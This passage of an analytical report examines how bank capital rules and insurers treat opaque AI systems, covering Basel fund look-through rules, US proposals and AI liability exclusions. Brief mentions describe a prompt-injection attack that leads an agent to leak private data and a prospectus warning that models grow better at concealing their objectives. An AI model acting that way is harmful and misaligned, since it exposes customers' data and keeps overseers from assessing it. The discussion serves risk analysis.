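Its proposed remedy is a pilot in which banks would report standard information about their controls, such as test results, unresolved audit findings, near misses and dependence on particular technology suppliers. Regulators would then check whether this information predicts losses better than size and past losses alone. The new information would not determine minimum capital or give banks automatic relief. The Board works on methods for measuring operational risk, so it stands to benefit if regulators want more measurement.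 Still, the pilot would provide evidence on whether poorly checked systems lose more money, which anyone designing a charge for opacity would otherwise have to assume.

### The American proposal of March 2026

The largest US banks must still use internal models of operational risk to calculate capital. On March 19, 2026, the three federal banking agencies proposed replacing these models with a standardised requirement. The Federal Reserve's fact sheet *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes a requirement that would be set for each bank "in line with its business volume", with reductions for activities where losses have been low. The requirement would apply to the largest and most internationally active banks, and others could opt in.

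The proposal also leaves out the internal loss multiplier. A 2023 version included the multiplier but never let it fall below 1, so past losses could only have increased a bank's capital requirement. *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher, explains that the new charge would depend solely on business volume. Banks would still have to collect and report loss data and keep an independent operational risk function, according to *Capital Recalibration*, a summary by the law firm Moore & Van Allen.

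The change would probably affect what determines capital more than how much is required. Large US banks currently calculate their requirements in two ways, with and without internal models, and must meet the stricter result. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) reproduces the agencies' estimates for the nine banking groups affected. Operational risk accounts for about $180 billion of their required capital under the approach that uses internal models, but $113 billion under whichever approach is binding. The new proposal, combined with planned changes to stress tests and to the surcharge on the largest banks, would raise the binding figure by about 15%, to $130 billion. The proposal would also remove the only calculation in which a bank's doubts about its own technology could affect the result.

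One proposed discount could become a problem as banks adopt AI. Only 30% of net income from investment management, investment services and some treasury services would count towards the business indicator, because these activities have had lower operational losses. A bank that handed its investment management to an opaque AI system would keep the discount, even though the loss record behind it comes largely from people and older software.

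For smaller banks that don't opt in, the connection to technology would be weaker still, because they would have no separate charge for operational risk. Simpson Thacher notes that the proposal instead slightly raises the capital they hold against loans, for example by adding five percentage points to the risk weights for home mortgages. A risk weight is the percentage by which a bank multiplies an asset's value before calculating the capital it needs. A bank with more mortgages would therefore hold more capital for operational risk, whatever AI it used.

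The rules were not yet final at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected the Fed to vote on them by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026). The agencies had not proposed an effective date, and the final text could differ from the March version.

### What a supervisor can add

Under the Basel rules, a supervisor can also require an individual bank to hold more capital than the formula produces. This add-on is the most plausible way for opacity to affect operational risk capital today. In the UK it is part of Pillar 2A, under which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can consider a bank's scenarios for severe losses as well as its past losses, and use its own judgement. ORX reports that, for banks with large past losses, the PRA prefers the add-on to the loss multiplier because it is more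 flexible.

A supervisor could use the same power on the bank with the closed payments system. The supervisor would ask for evidence that the €400 million failure in the bank's scenario had a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening. If the bank had only the developer's word, the supervisor could add €100 million to its requirement until the bank produced test results, logs or an outside audit. At 8%, the add-on would cost €8 million a year, probably far more than an audit with access to internal documents and staff, so the bank would have a strong incentive to get one if the developer allowed it.

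A bank that rents its AI can't inspect the model itself, and the developer might refuse to let auditors do so. The bank could still test the system in its own operations, limit what the system may do without approval, or move to a supplier that accepts audits. A capital add-on for one small bank would barely affect a large AI developer, but if supervisors imposed add-ons on all the major banks, developers that wanted their business would have a reason to give auditors access.

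A regulator has used a capital add-on against weak technology before, although the case did not involve AI. In 2022, hackers stole data on millions of customers from the Australian health insurer Medibank. The next year, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority raised Medibank's capital requirement by A$250 million until it fixed weaknesses in its information security. The incentive was well designed because Medibank could remove the add-on by fixing the weaknesses. But the regulator acted after the breach had exposed them. To charge for opacity, a supervisor would have to act before anything had gone wrong, which is harder to justify to a bank that objects. Supervisors also rarely publish the reasons for each part of a bank's add-on, so one that covered an opaque AI system could exist without outsiders knowing.

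US supervisors rely more on annual stress tests, which help to set a separate buffer for each large bank. The Federal Reserve projects operational losses in these tests with its own statistical model. This avoids relying on the bank's judgement, but a new AI system would affect the projection only if one of the model's inputs reflected it.

Add-ons also bring back some of the inconsistency that helped end internal models, since two supervisors could reach very different figures for the same system. But a supervisor, unlike a bank, doesn't save money by choosing a lower figure. A fixed rule for missing information would be more consistent, and bank regulators already use one for investment funds whose holdings a bank cannot see.

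## Where do bank rules already charge for what cannot be inspected?

Bank regulation probably comes closest to charging directly for opacity when a bank buys shares in an investment fund. The bank's capital requirement depends on how much it can find out about what the fund owns. The rule dates from the Basel Committee's *Capital requirements for banks' equity investments in funds* (2013), part of an international effort to regulate finance outside the banking system. It has three approaches, each more conservative than the last. The Committee said it wanted to give banks an incentive to manage these investments better.

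### Three prices for the same fund

Suppose a bank owns €10 million of a fund that never borrows. Half of the fund's money is in top-rated government bonds, which have a risk weight of 0%, and half is in corporate bonds rated A, which have a risk weight of 50%. The bank must hold capital worth 8% of its risk-weighted assets, the Basel minimum.

If the bank can see the holdings, it must use the look-through approach, which applies their actual risk weights as though the bank owned the bonds itself. The average risk weight is 25%, so the bank needs €10 million × 25% × 8%, or €200,000, of capital. The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Equity investments in funds*, set two conditions. The fund must report at least as often as the bank does, in enough detail to work out the risk weights. An independent third party, such as the custodian bank that keeps the fund's securities, must also verify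 the holdings, but the rules don't require an external audit. A bank that lacks the data to calculate the risk weights can rely on a third party's calculation, but must then multiply the result by 1.2.

If the bank can't meet those conditions, it can use the fund's mandate, which sets out what the fund may buy. The bank then assumes that the fund invests as much as the mandate allows in the assets with the highest capital requirements. Suppose the mandate allows up to 80% in corporate bonds of any rating and requires top-rated government bonds for the rest. Because the corporate bonds can have any rating, they get a risk weight of 150%, so the average is 120% and the bank needs €960,000 of capital.

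If neither approach is feasible, the risk weight is 1,250%. Since 1,250% × 8% is 100%, the bank must hold capital equal to its entire €10 million stake, enough to absorb a total loss.

| What the bank can establish | Average risk weight | Capital for the €10m stake | Yearly cost if capital costs 8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified holdings | 25% | €200,000 | €16,000 |
| Verified holdings, but a third party calculates the risk weights | 30% | €240,000 | €19,200 |
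| The mandate only | 120% | €960,000 | €76,800 |
| Neither | 1,250% | €10,000,000 | €800,000 |

The fund owns the same bonds in every row. A bank that knows only the mandate could save about €61,000 a year by getting a verified list of holdings, and the list probably costs much less than that because the custodian already has it.

The rule also removes a reason to hide risky holdings. If an insurer charges the developers of all closed AI agents the group's average price, the riskiest developers have a reason to refuse tests. Under the bank rule, a bank that can't see a fund's holdings must assume the worst mix that the mandate allows, so seeing the real holdings should never raise its capital requirement. A fund that already holds the riskiest permitted bonds therefore gains nothing from secrecy. The drawback is that the requirement is far too high for safe funds that keep their holdings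 secret. The fund in the example requires nearly five times as much capital when the bank can't see inside it, and the rule treats a manager who hides positions from competitors the same as one who hides bad loans.

A small hidden part of a fund can account for most of the capital a bank needs. Banks may combine the approaches for a single fund. Suppose a bank can verify 90% of the holdings and knows nothing about the other 10%. The average risk weight is 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 1,250%, or 147.5%. The bank needs €1.18 million of capital, of which €1 million is for the hidden 10%.

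Borrowing by the fund increases the charge, because the bank multiplies the average risk weight by the ratio of the fund's assets to its equity, up to the 1,250% maximum. If the fund borrowed enough to double its assets and bought more of the same bonds, the look-through requirement would double to €400,000. A bank that knows only the mandate must assume that the fund has borrowed as much as it is allowed to.

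The rules are stricter for funds that own other funds. If Fund A owns part of Fund B, which owns part of Fund C, the bank can look through to C's holdings only if it has also looked through B. Otherwise it must apply a 1,250% risk weight to the investment in C, even if C publishes its holdings every day. An opaque fund therefore raises the capital requirement for every fund below it in the chain.

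### Charging for thin evidence

Other bank rules charge for gaps in evidence about prices, borrowers, models and bundles of loans.

Large banks can use their own models to set capital against trading losses, but only for market prices and rates that they can observe often enough. The chapter on model requirements in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks to count only "real" prices, at which somebody traded or made a binding offer to trade, and to exclude valuations. Counting at most one price a day, a bank must find 100 in a year for an interest rate or share price to qualify, or 24 if every 90-day period has at least four.

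The bank counts the prices itself. If it gets prices from a data vendor, an auditor must have checked the vendor's data, and the supervisor can bar the bank from using them. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for EU banks, explains in its *Final RTS on criteria for assessing risk factor modellability* (2020) that the test is meant to ensure the prices in a bank's model are liquid and observable. When a price fails the test, the bank must work out a separate charge from a stress scenario, with much less allowance for gains in one market offsetting losses in another. If the supervisor rejects the scenario, the bank must assume the largest possible loss.

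This test measures opacity much more than danger, since a price that barely moves will still fail if it is rarely traded. The count is easy to check but is only a proxy. A trade that reveals the two-year interest rate can count as evidence about the three-year rate, because the Committee's standard bands group all maturities from 18 months to four years. A bank can also pass the test with one set of prices and build its model with another, although it must convince its supervisor that the second set is suitable.

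Many large banks estimate the probability that each type of borrower will default on a loan. The Basel rules require them to add a margin of conservatism to these estimates, which must be larger when the data and methods are worse and the likely range of error is wider. The EBA's 2017 guidelines on default estimates separate the margin into parts for flawed data or methods, for changes such as looser lending standards, and for ordinary statistical error.

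Suppose two banks estimate a default rate of 1%, one from 1,000 borrowers and the other from 100,000. If borrowers default independently, the standard errors are about 0.31 and 0.03 percentage points. If each bank adds one standard error to its estimate, the rates become 1.31% and 1.03%, so the bank with less evidence holds more capital for loans that may be equally safe. Staff who did not build the model must validate it, and the supervisor must approve its use. But the bank still estimates its own uncertainty, which was one of the main weaknesses of the old operational risk models.

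Banks must also check their trading models against each day's results. Under the backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank compares each day's loss with a level that, according to the model, losses should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should have two or three of these exceptions. With up to four, the bank multiplies the model's output by 1.5 to get its capital requirement. The multiplier rises to 1.7 at five exceptions and 2 at ten, when the supervisor may also ban the model. If the model's output is €100 million, ten exceptions would raise the requirement from about €150 million to €200 million. The Basel Committee requires a risk control unit inside the bank, independent of the traders, to run the tests.

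Most of this is a charge for being wrong, but a small rule about missing data charges for opacity. If the bank can't produce the day's profit or loss, or the model's estimate for that day, the day counts as an exception, so the bank can't improve its score by losing the records of bad days.

Backtesting can penalize an accurate model or miss a bad one. If exceptions are independent, an accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more in a year, which would raise its multiplier. A bad model whose losses exceed the limit on 3% of days has about a 13% chance of four or fewer, which would avoid the increase. These error rates are tolerable for an event expected once every 100 days, but backtesting would be useless for an AI failure expected once every 1,000 years.

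Securitisations, which bundle loans and sell claims on the payments, can get a discount instead of a surcharge. If a securitisation is "simple, transparent and comparable" under the Basel criteria, the minimum risk weight for the safest claims falls from 15% to 10%. For a €10 million holding at the minimum weight, that reduces required capital from €120,000 to €80,000. The seller must disclose enough for the investing bank to check the criteria itself, and an independent party should review the initial pool of loans. The loans must also meet limits on credit risk and on how much of the pool any one borrower accounts for. Because the discount depends on both safety and transparency, its size doesn't show what transparency alone is worth.

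### Letting banks use models they can't explain

Some banks already use AI to calculate their capital requirements. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, in their paper on explaining AI, give the example of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which has used machine learning for credit risk. If the model is wrong, the bank may hold too little capital against its loans. This is a narrower issue than holding capital against an AI agent's mistakes.

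Supervisors generally expect banks to understand a model's assumptions and limits, and to check riskier models more intensively. A model that has an important use but that nobody can explain will get a high risk rating and face the strictest demands for explanation. National rules differ on purchased models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks that a purchased model they don't fully understand is unfit for purpose, whereas Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to validate such a model with the best information available.

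Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could sometimes waive the standards for explanation. They argue that banning models that fall short would stop banks and insurers from using some that manage risk better, which could harm customers and financial stability. To qualify, a model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and fall only slightly short of the standard for explanation. The supervisor would also consider how risky the use was. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results, some of them run by third parties, and mechanisms that automatically halt the model in extreme conditions. For uses that could seriously damage the bank or its customers, the bank might have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

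The case for waivers is good when results arrive quickly. A fraud detection model checks thousands of transactions a day, so the bank can soon see whether it outperforms a simpler model. Loan defaults take years to appear, and a model that looks better in a boom may do worse in the next recession. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want banks to compare models under substantially different scenarios, which would help, but someone would have to devise those scenarios. They also cite Canadian work that casts doubt on whether complex models are always more accurate.

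They are more cautious about regulatory capital, and suggest allowing hard-to-explain models only for some types of risk or setting a stricter output floor. An output floor is a lower limit on the result of a bank's models. The Basel version, once fully phased in, requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the regulator's standard formulas would give.

Suppose those formulas give a bank €10 billion of risk-weighted assets, while its AI model gives €6 billion. The current floor would raise the figure to €7.25 billion, so the bank would need €580 million of capital at 8%. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't propose a level for the stricter floor, but at 85% the bank would need €680 million, and the extra €100 million would cost it about €8 million a year.

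A stricter floor limits how much a bank can benefit from an opaque model's errors, and the regulator can enforce it without understanding the model. But it raises requirements only for banks whose models produce figures below the floor. If the AI model had given €9 billion, neither floor would have had any effect, however opaque the model was. A stricter floor also gives the bank no reason to improve its explanations unless the floor falls when they get better.

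### What American guidance left out

In April 2026 the three US federal banking agencies replaced their 15-year-old guidance on how banks should build, test and monitor models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers simpler AI models, so it applies to a bank's machine-learning credit score but not to a language model that answers customers.

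The practical effect of leaving some AI out of the guidance is smaller than it sounds, because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The agencies also expect banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded AI. But for that AI, banks lose a common description of how to test a system when the supplier won't share its code, data or methods. For the models it covers, the guidance says banks should still validate the supplier's product and keep checking its results.

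The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still only planned in July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

By June, bank examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. The same month, attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which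 had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance (Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

On November 4, the OCC gave its examiners *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for generative and agentic AI. The title is the agency's new term for AI, taken from a recent executive order. The framework suggests classifying systems by their consequences, autonomy and human oversight, and using stronger controls where a failure would do more damage. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

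The OCC's way of ranking danger is sensible, but opacity has a minor role in it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability and provenance among many factors that a bank could consider. The framework sets no requirements for banks and instructs examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Examiners may therefore ask a bank more questions about an opaque agent, but the framework does not require the bank to hold extra capital for it.

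### A fund rule for AI

Regulators could adapt the fund rule to the bank with the closed payments system, whose worst plausible failure would cost €400 million. If independent testers had full access and good records, the bank would hold capital based on their findings, say €300,000. If it knew only what the system was able to do, it would hold capital for the most damaging of those actions. If it had neither test findings nor knowledge of the system's limits, it would hold the full €400 million.

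The mandate approach seems the most useful of the three for AI, because an agent's permissions work like a fund's mandate and the bank can set them without the developer's help. If the bank's own payment software blocked the agent from sending more than €2 million a day, and staff checked every account each evening, the agent could lose at most €2 million in payments before someone noticed. That would be the capital requirement, even if nobody outside the developer had tested the model. Telling the agent not to exceed €2 million wouldn't qualify, since it might ignore the instruction. The payment limit wouldn't prevent other harms, such as leaked customer data, which would need their own limits.

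The rule for layers of funds would carry over too. A bank often buys an agent from a software company that built it on another developer's model. If the software company won't reveal how it uses the model, a thorough audit of the model itself is much less useful to the bank.

The look-through approach does not transfer to AI models. It works for funds because a custodian can list every bond a fund owns on a given day, and the Basel rules already have a risk weight for each, but nobody can list what an AI model will do next month, even with all its parameters. Tests only sample the model's behaviour, so a supervisor would need graded levels of evidence instead of a single condition that a bank either meets or fails. The trading rules may be a better guide, because they impose a charge until there are enough observations. But they depend on events that happen often, and the €400 million failure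 would be rare.

AI also has no equivalent of the custodian, an independent firm that already holds the information, so an auditor would usually need the developer's permission to see it.

The fall-back risk weight of 1,250% is always enough for a fund, because a bank can't lose more than it put in. But a bank that rents an AI agent for €100,000 a year could lose thousands of times that amount. The charge would have to depend on the damage the agent could do, and regulators have no table of risk weights based on that damage. Insurers have an easier version of this problem, because a policy's limit caps their losses and they can refuse to cover AI at all.

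## What do insurers cover today, and what do they exclude?

Insurers, unlike bank regulators, can simply refuse to deal with AI, and many have begun to do so. Until 2026, most businesses had some insurance against AI failures without having asked for it. Their liability policies listed the kinds of harm the insurer would pay for and didn't mention AI, so a person injured by an AI system's mistake had much the same claim as one injured by an employee's. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*

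Under silent cover, insurers don't charge for opacity. If the insurer never asks which AI a shop uses, the shop with the closed refund agent pays the same premium as the shop with the open one. The insurer also takes on losses it never priced. Lyons gives the example of a factory's AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective parts, so one fault leads to thousands of identical claims.

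Insurers discovered that ordinary policies covered losses from cyberattacks, so they excluded those losses and sold separate cyber insurance. Lyons expects the same to happen with AI, but faster.

### What the new exclusions remove

The standard American exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that drafts policy wordings for much of the industry. ISO published six forms in July 2025, for use from January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, amends commercial general liability insurance, which mainly covers businesses against claims by people they injure. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, when the harm arises out of generative AI. One narrower form removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and another removes it only for injury and damage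 from finished products and completed work.

Verisk's broad definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system trained on data that can create "content or responses". Verisk based it on definitions from government bodies and insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from the insurance agents' association Big “I”.

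The form also sets no minimum for how much the AI must have contributed to a claim. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a contractor who uses AI for only one cost estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay.

CG 40 47 would change little for the refund agent, though, because general liability insurance doesn't cover ordinary financial losses such as mistaken refunds. The shop could try to recover the money from the agent's developer, whose errors and omissions insurance covers clients' losses from faulty services or technology. But Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading to this insurance too. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed an "absolute" AI exclusion in late 2025 that applies to errors and omissions policies and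 to those that protect company directors. Other insurers write their own definitions of AI, some of which name autonomous agents. A presenter quoted in Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* thought such wording could exclude any loss in which AI played a role.

It is not clear how many policies contain these exclusions. Trades Coverage, a firm that sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 records of AI exclusions filed with state regulators up to July 31, 2026, and 2,369 of them had taken effect. An insurer that files one form in every state creates about 50 such records, so the 2,369 could represent fewer than 50 nationwide filings. Filing a form also allows an insurer to use it but does not require it to. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) has a headline that equates filings with policies, but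 the article does show that the large insurers Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed exclusions by April.

Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the company's AI exclusion forms, didn't know in July how many insurers were adopting them (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broker Gallagher tells builders in *What construction companies should know* that one of the forms, CG 40 47, is "beginning to appear" on policies. My guess is that most businesses still have silent cover, under policies that don't mention AI, but that many will lose it over the next few annual renewals.

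Lam defends the exclusions as a way of keeping insurers in the market, since an underwriter who can't exclude AI from a policy might turn the customer away. This is a good argument for a builder, who keeps cover for falls and fires, but a much weaker one for a company whose whole product is an AI agent, because little is left to insure. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warns that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns its money by arranging cover, but the worry seems reasonable because one AI-assisted estimate could put a whole building project in dispute.

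The CG 40 47 exclusion applies equally to a thoroughly audited model and a completely closed one, so its wording gives developers no reason to give outsiders access to their models. The form is optional, though, and an underwriter could leave it off for a customer with good test results. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Jergler, expects that some insurers may charge extra for AI instead of excluding it.

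Exclusions may also prolong the lack of loss data that led to them, because an insurer that excludes AI losses won't build a loss history from its own claims. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a federal database of AI incidents to provide that history.

### Policies that name AI

A smaller group of insurers sells affirmative cover, which explicitly names AI losses. Start-ups called managing general agents design and sell much of it, while established insurers carry the risk. The table lists the main specialist products as *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* describes them.

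| Product | What it covers | Who carries the risk | Highest limit listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Munich Re aiSure | A system performing worse than its developer guaranteed | Munich Re | None listed |
| Armilla AI Liability | Liability for model errors and agent failures | Chaucer, Axis Capital | $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Liability for agents' false statements, copyright infringement and data leaks | Insurers in the Lloyd's of London market | $50 million |
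| Testudo AI Liability | AI liability for mid-sized companies | Insurers in the Lloyd's of London market | None listed |

Munich Re's product, which dates from 2018, is the oldest. It backs performance guarantees that developers give their customers. Suppose the refund agent's developer guarantees that the agent will handle at least 99% of refunds correctly. If the figure falls to 97%, the developer owes the shops compensation and Munich Re covers the cost. Munich Re charges by volume and limits its payout on each guarantee. It also receives regular reports, which give it a chance to notice when several insured systems get worse together.

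This arrangement works well even when nobody can interpret the model, because nobody has to explain why its accuracy fell. It requires reliable records and an agreed way to measure performance. It suits frequent mistakes much better than rare disasters such as a leak of the customer database.

The other three products are liability insurance. They pay legal claims against the policyholder over what the AI did, so they could cover a rare failure, but only if someone establishes that the AI caused the harm. Armilla launched its policy in April 2025 and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026, and Testudo started underwriting that same month. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against AIUC-1, a standard it also promotes. This is the clearest published example of an insurer asking for independent evidence, although a company that sells both the standard and the insurance has some reason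 not to make the audit too hard.

Large insurers have mostly added AI to cyber policies. Axa XL introduced an endorsement for generative AI in October 2024. Since December 2025, Coalition has sold one that pays the costs of responding to a deepfake. If the deepfake tricks an employee into sending money to a thief, recovering the money still depends on the wording of the company's crime insurance. Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re offer AI cover to customers of Google Cloud. Chubb is also filing to exclude other AI losses, which suggests that it wants to choose which AI customers it insures.

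Small businesses have fewer options. Rosanes reports that no admitted insurer sells a product that replaces the coverage the ISO forms remove. Admitted insurers follow state rules on prices and wording, and a state fund protects customers if an insurer fails. By contrast, when ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. HSB, a subsidiary of Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026, which should fill part of the gap.

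### Which threats can a business insure?

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items as of May 2026: 14 AI products, six older types of insurance that might provide silent cover, and six kinds of exclusion. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 combinations from public material, using language models to help find sources, and settled disagreements by discussion. They recorded whether the insurer claims to cover the threat, excludes it, leaves the matter unclear or takes no public position.

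Insurers had taken a discernible position on 461 combinations. They claimed to cover the threat in 53% of these, excluded it in 20%, and had an unclear position in 28%. The table applies some of the findings to the shop.

| Threat | Example | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | The agent invents a returns policy and a customer sues | Several products claim to cover it |
| Model drift | Accuracy falls as the shop's products change | Several products claim to cover it |
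| Unapproved AI use by staff | An employee pastes customer records into a private chatbot | No product claims to cover it, and several insurers exclude it |
| No record of components | The shop can't find out which model or data the agent relies on | Mostly silent, with no product claiming to cover it |
| Failure at a model provider | One bad update breaks the agents of thousands of shops | No product covers the combined losses |

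The 53% figure probably overstates how much insurers cover. The researchers counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, and they didn't examine signed policies. This method favors vague promises. They credited AIUC with covering 44 of the 55 threats, and Munich Re, whose guarantee is narrower but more precise, with 12. They counted the ISO forms as excluding only three threats, although they acknowledge that the phrase "arising out of" could exclude far more. The percentages also aren't weighted by sales, so a product with ten customers counts as much as an exclusion on a million policies. The researchers disclose most of these limitations and call their coverage figures an upper bound.

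The researchers then tested eight representative threats against six conditions for insurability: losses should be random, possible to estimate, independent of each other, limited in size, affordable to insure and unintentional. Hallucination and drift met all six. Failure at a model provider did not meet the conditions on independence, size and affordability. I am less confident than the researchers about hallucination, because a bad update at a provider could make agents hallucinate at thousands of businesses at once, which would make a fault that is insurable at one business uninsurable across all of them.

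The mapping is less helpful on opacity because the researchers' shortened version of the 1982 criteria no longer lists information asymmetry separately. They also classified threats rather than systems, so their results can't show whether a closed agent gets worse terms than an open one.

A follow-up study by some of the same researchers compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products claimed to cover model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while only three claimed to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers may prefer losses they can measure and limit by contract, as Munich Re does with drift. But a gradual fall in accuracy rarely makes the news, so drift may cost businesses more than the incident count suggests.

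### How much cover can developers buy?

The largest AI developers need far more cover than any product in the first table provides. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks with help from the broker Aon. According to Insurance Journal (2025), another of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover was far too little for the lawsuits OpenAI faced. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the newspaper that insurers generally lacked "enough capacity" for model providers. OpenAI had discussed setting aside investors' money and creating a captive, an insurer that a firm owns to insure itself.

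Anthropic had similar difficulties and was also considering using investors' money for legal settlements (Semafor, *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims*, 2025). Its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). That settlement, 30 times AIUC's limit, concerned books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, so the shortfall is weak evidence of how insurers treat a model whose behaviour is hard to check.

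Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, warns that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the prospectus also mentions a possible lack of expertise.

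A shortage of capacity comes from the size of the possible loss, and would remain even if outsiders understood the model perfectly. A shortage of expertise is more closely related to opacity, and testing could reduce it. According to Nolan, the prospectus also warns that Anthropic's models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that the company's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". If that happened, an insurer would have to price a risk that even the developer found harder to assess. Companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that any insurer has refused Anthropic cover for that reason.

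Developers also take on some of their customers' risks. According to Sellers, Anthropic has given some indemnities (promises to compensate others for certain losses) with no maximum. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* describes model providers' indemnities as narrow, because providers won't accept open-ended liability for everything customers do with a model. These accounts are compatible if an indemnity has no limit on the amount but applies only to certain claims, such as copyright. A shop whose AI agent leaks its customer database might then get nothing from the model's developer.

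### Price or refusal?

None of the product terms described in the mapping tie the price or limit to how much the system has been tested, how much access the insurer gets or how well anyone can explain the system. AIUC's audit comes closest, but it is described publicly as a condition of cover, with no better price for a better result. Armilla refers to public lists of security threats when pricing its separate product warranty, and HSB uses such lists in its underwriting. Insurers that cover discrimination claims by employees increasingly ask for documented controls on bias.

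Insurers' unpublished pricing may be more sophisticated. Many specialist policies are surplus-lines insurance, which state regulators largely let insurers price as they like, so the formulas are rarely public. Underwriters of these policies may well give discounts for good logs or a thorough audit, but a developer deciding whether to pay for an audit can't look up how much it would save.

Insurers don't seem to price some features of AI systems that are fairly easy to check. The refund agent can read private customer data, receives messages from strangers and can send information out of the company. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta", because a stranger can hide an instruction in a message that makes the agent send out the private data. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks the attack, and, as with the CaMeL defence, an outsider can verify the change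 without understanding the model. Yet the researchers found that current public insurance products don't appear to price this change directly.

So far, insurers have therefore responded mainly by excluding AI or limiting cover, and less through price. Anthropic's prospectus reports rising costs for insuring its directors and officers, but that would probably happen to any company going public. Most refusals also depend on whether a loss involved AI, or how large it could be, rather than on whether anyone could check the system. The closed refund agent's developer would probably lose access to AIUC's cover if it refused an audit, but a shop whose general liability policy includes CG 40 47 would get the same exclusion with either agent.

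## How could an underwriter turn evidence about a model into a price?

An underwriter who wants to price an AI system instead of excluding it has very little claims history. While car insurers can count the crashes of millions of similar drivers, most specialist AI policies are less than two years old, and the models keep changing. Trout and colleagues estimate in their July 2026 report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. By the time an insurer had three years of claims, most would concern models no longer in use.

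Waiting for more data may not help much. The trade association techUK (2026) says that even after 15 to 20 years of records, past cyber incidents have limited predictive value because the threats change so quickly. The more advanced cyber insurers now also scan their customers' systems for weaknesses. Trout and colleagues say that the quarter of cyber insurers with the lowest claims relative to premiums do far better than the market average, and they credit this partly to such scrutiny. But those insurers were selected by the same ratio used to compare them with the market, so some were probably just lucky that year.

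Freddie Scarratt of Gallagher Re told a panel covered by The Royal Gazette that insurers can study lawsuits to estimate how often claims arise and how much they cost, or they can "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". An early paper, Ge and Zhu's *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023), suggested adjusting premiums as the uncertainty about an AI system changes. Newer proposals are more specific about the evidence an insurer would use.

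### Test scores instead of claims

Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × shared-model loading) / (1 − profit margin)

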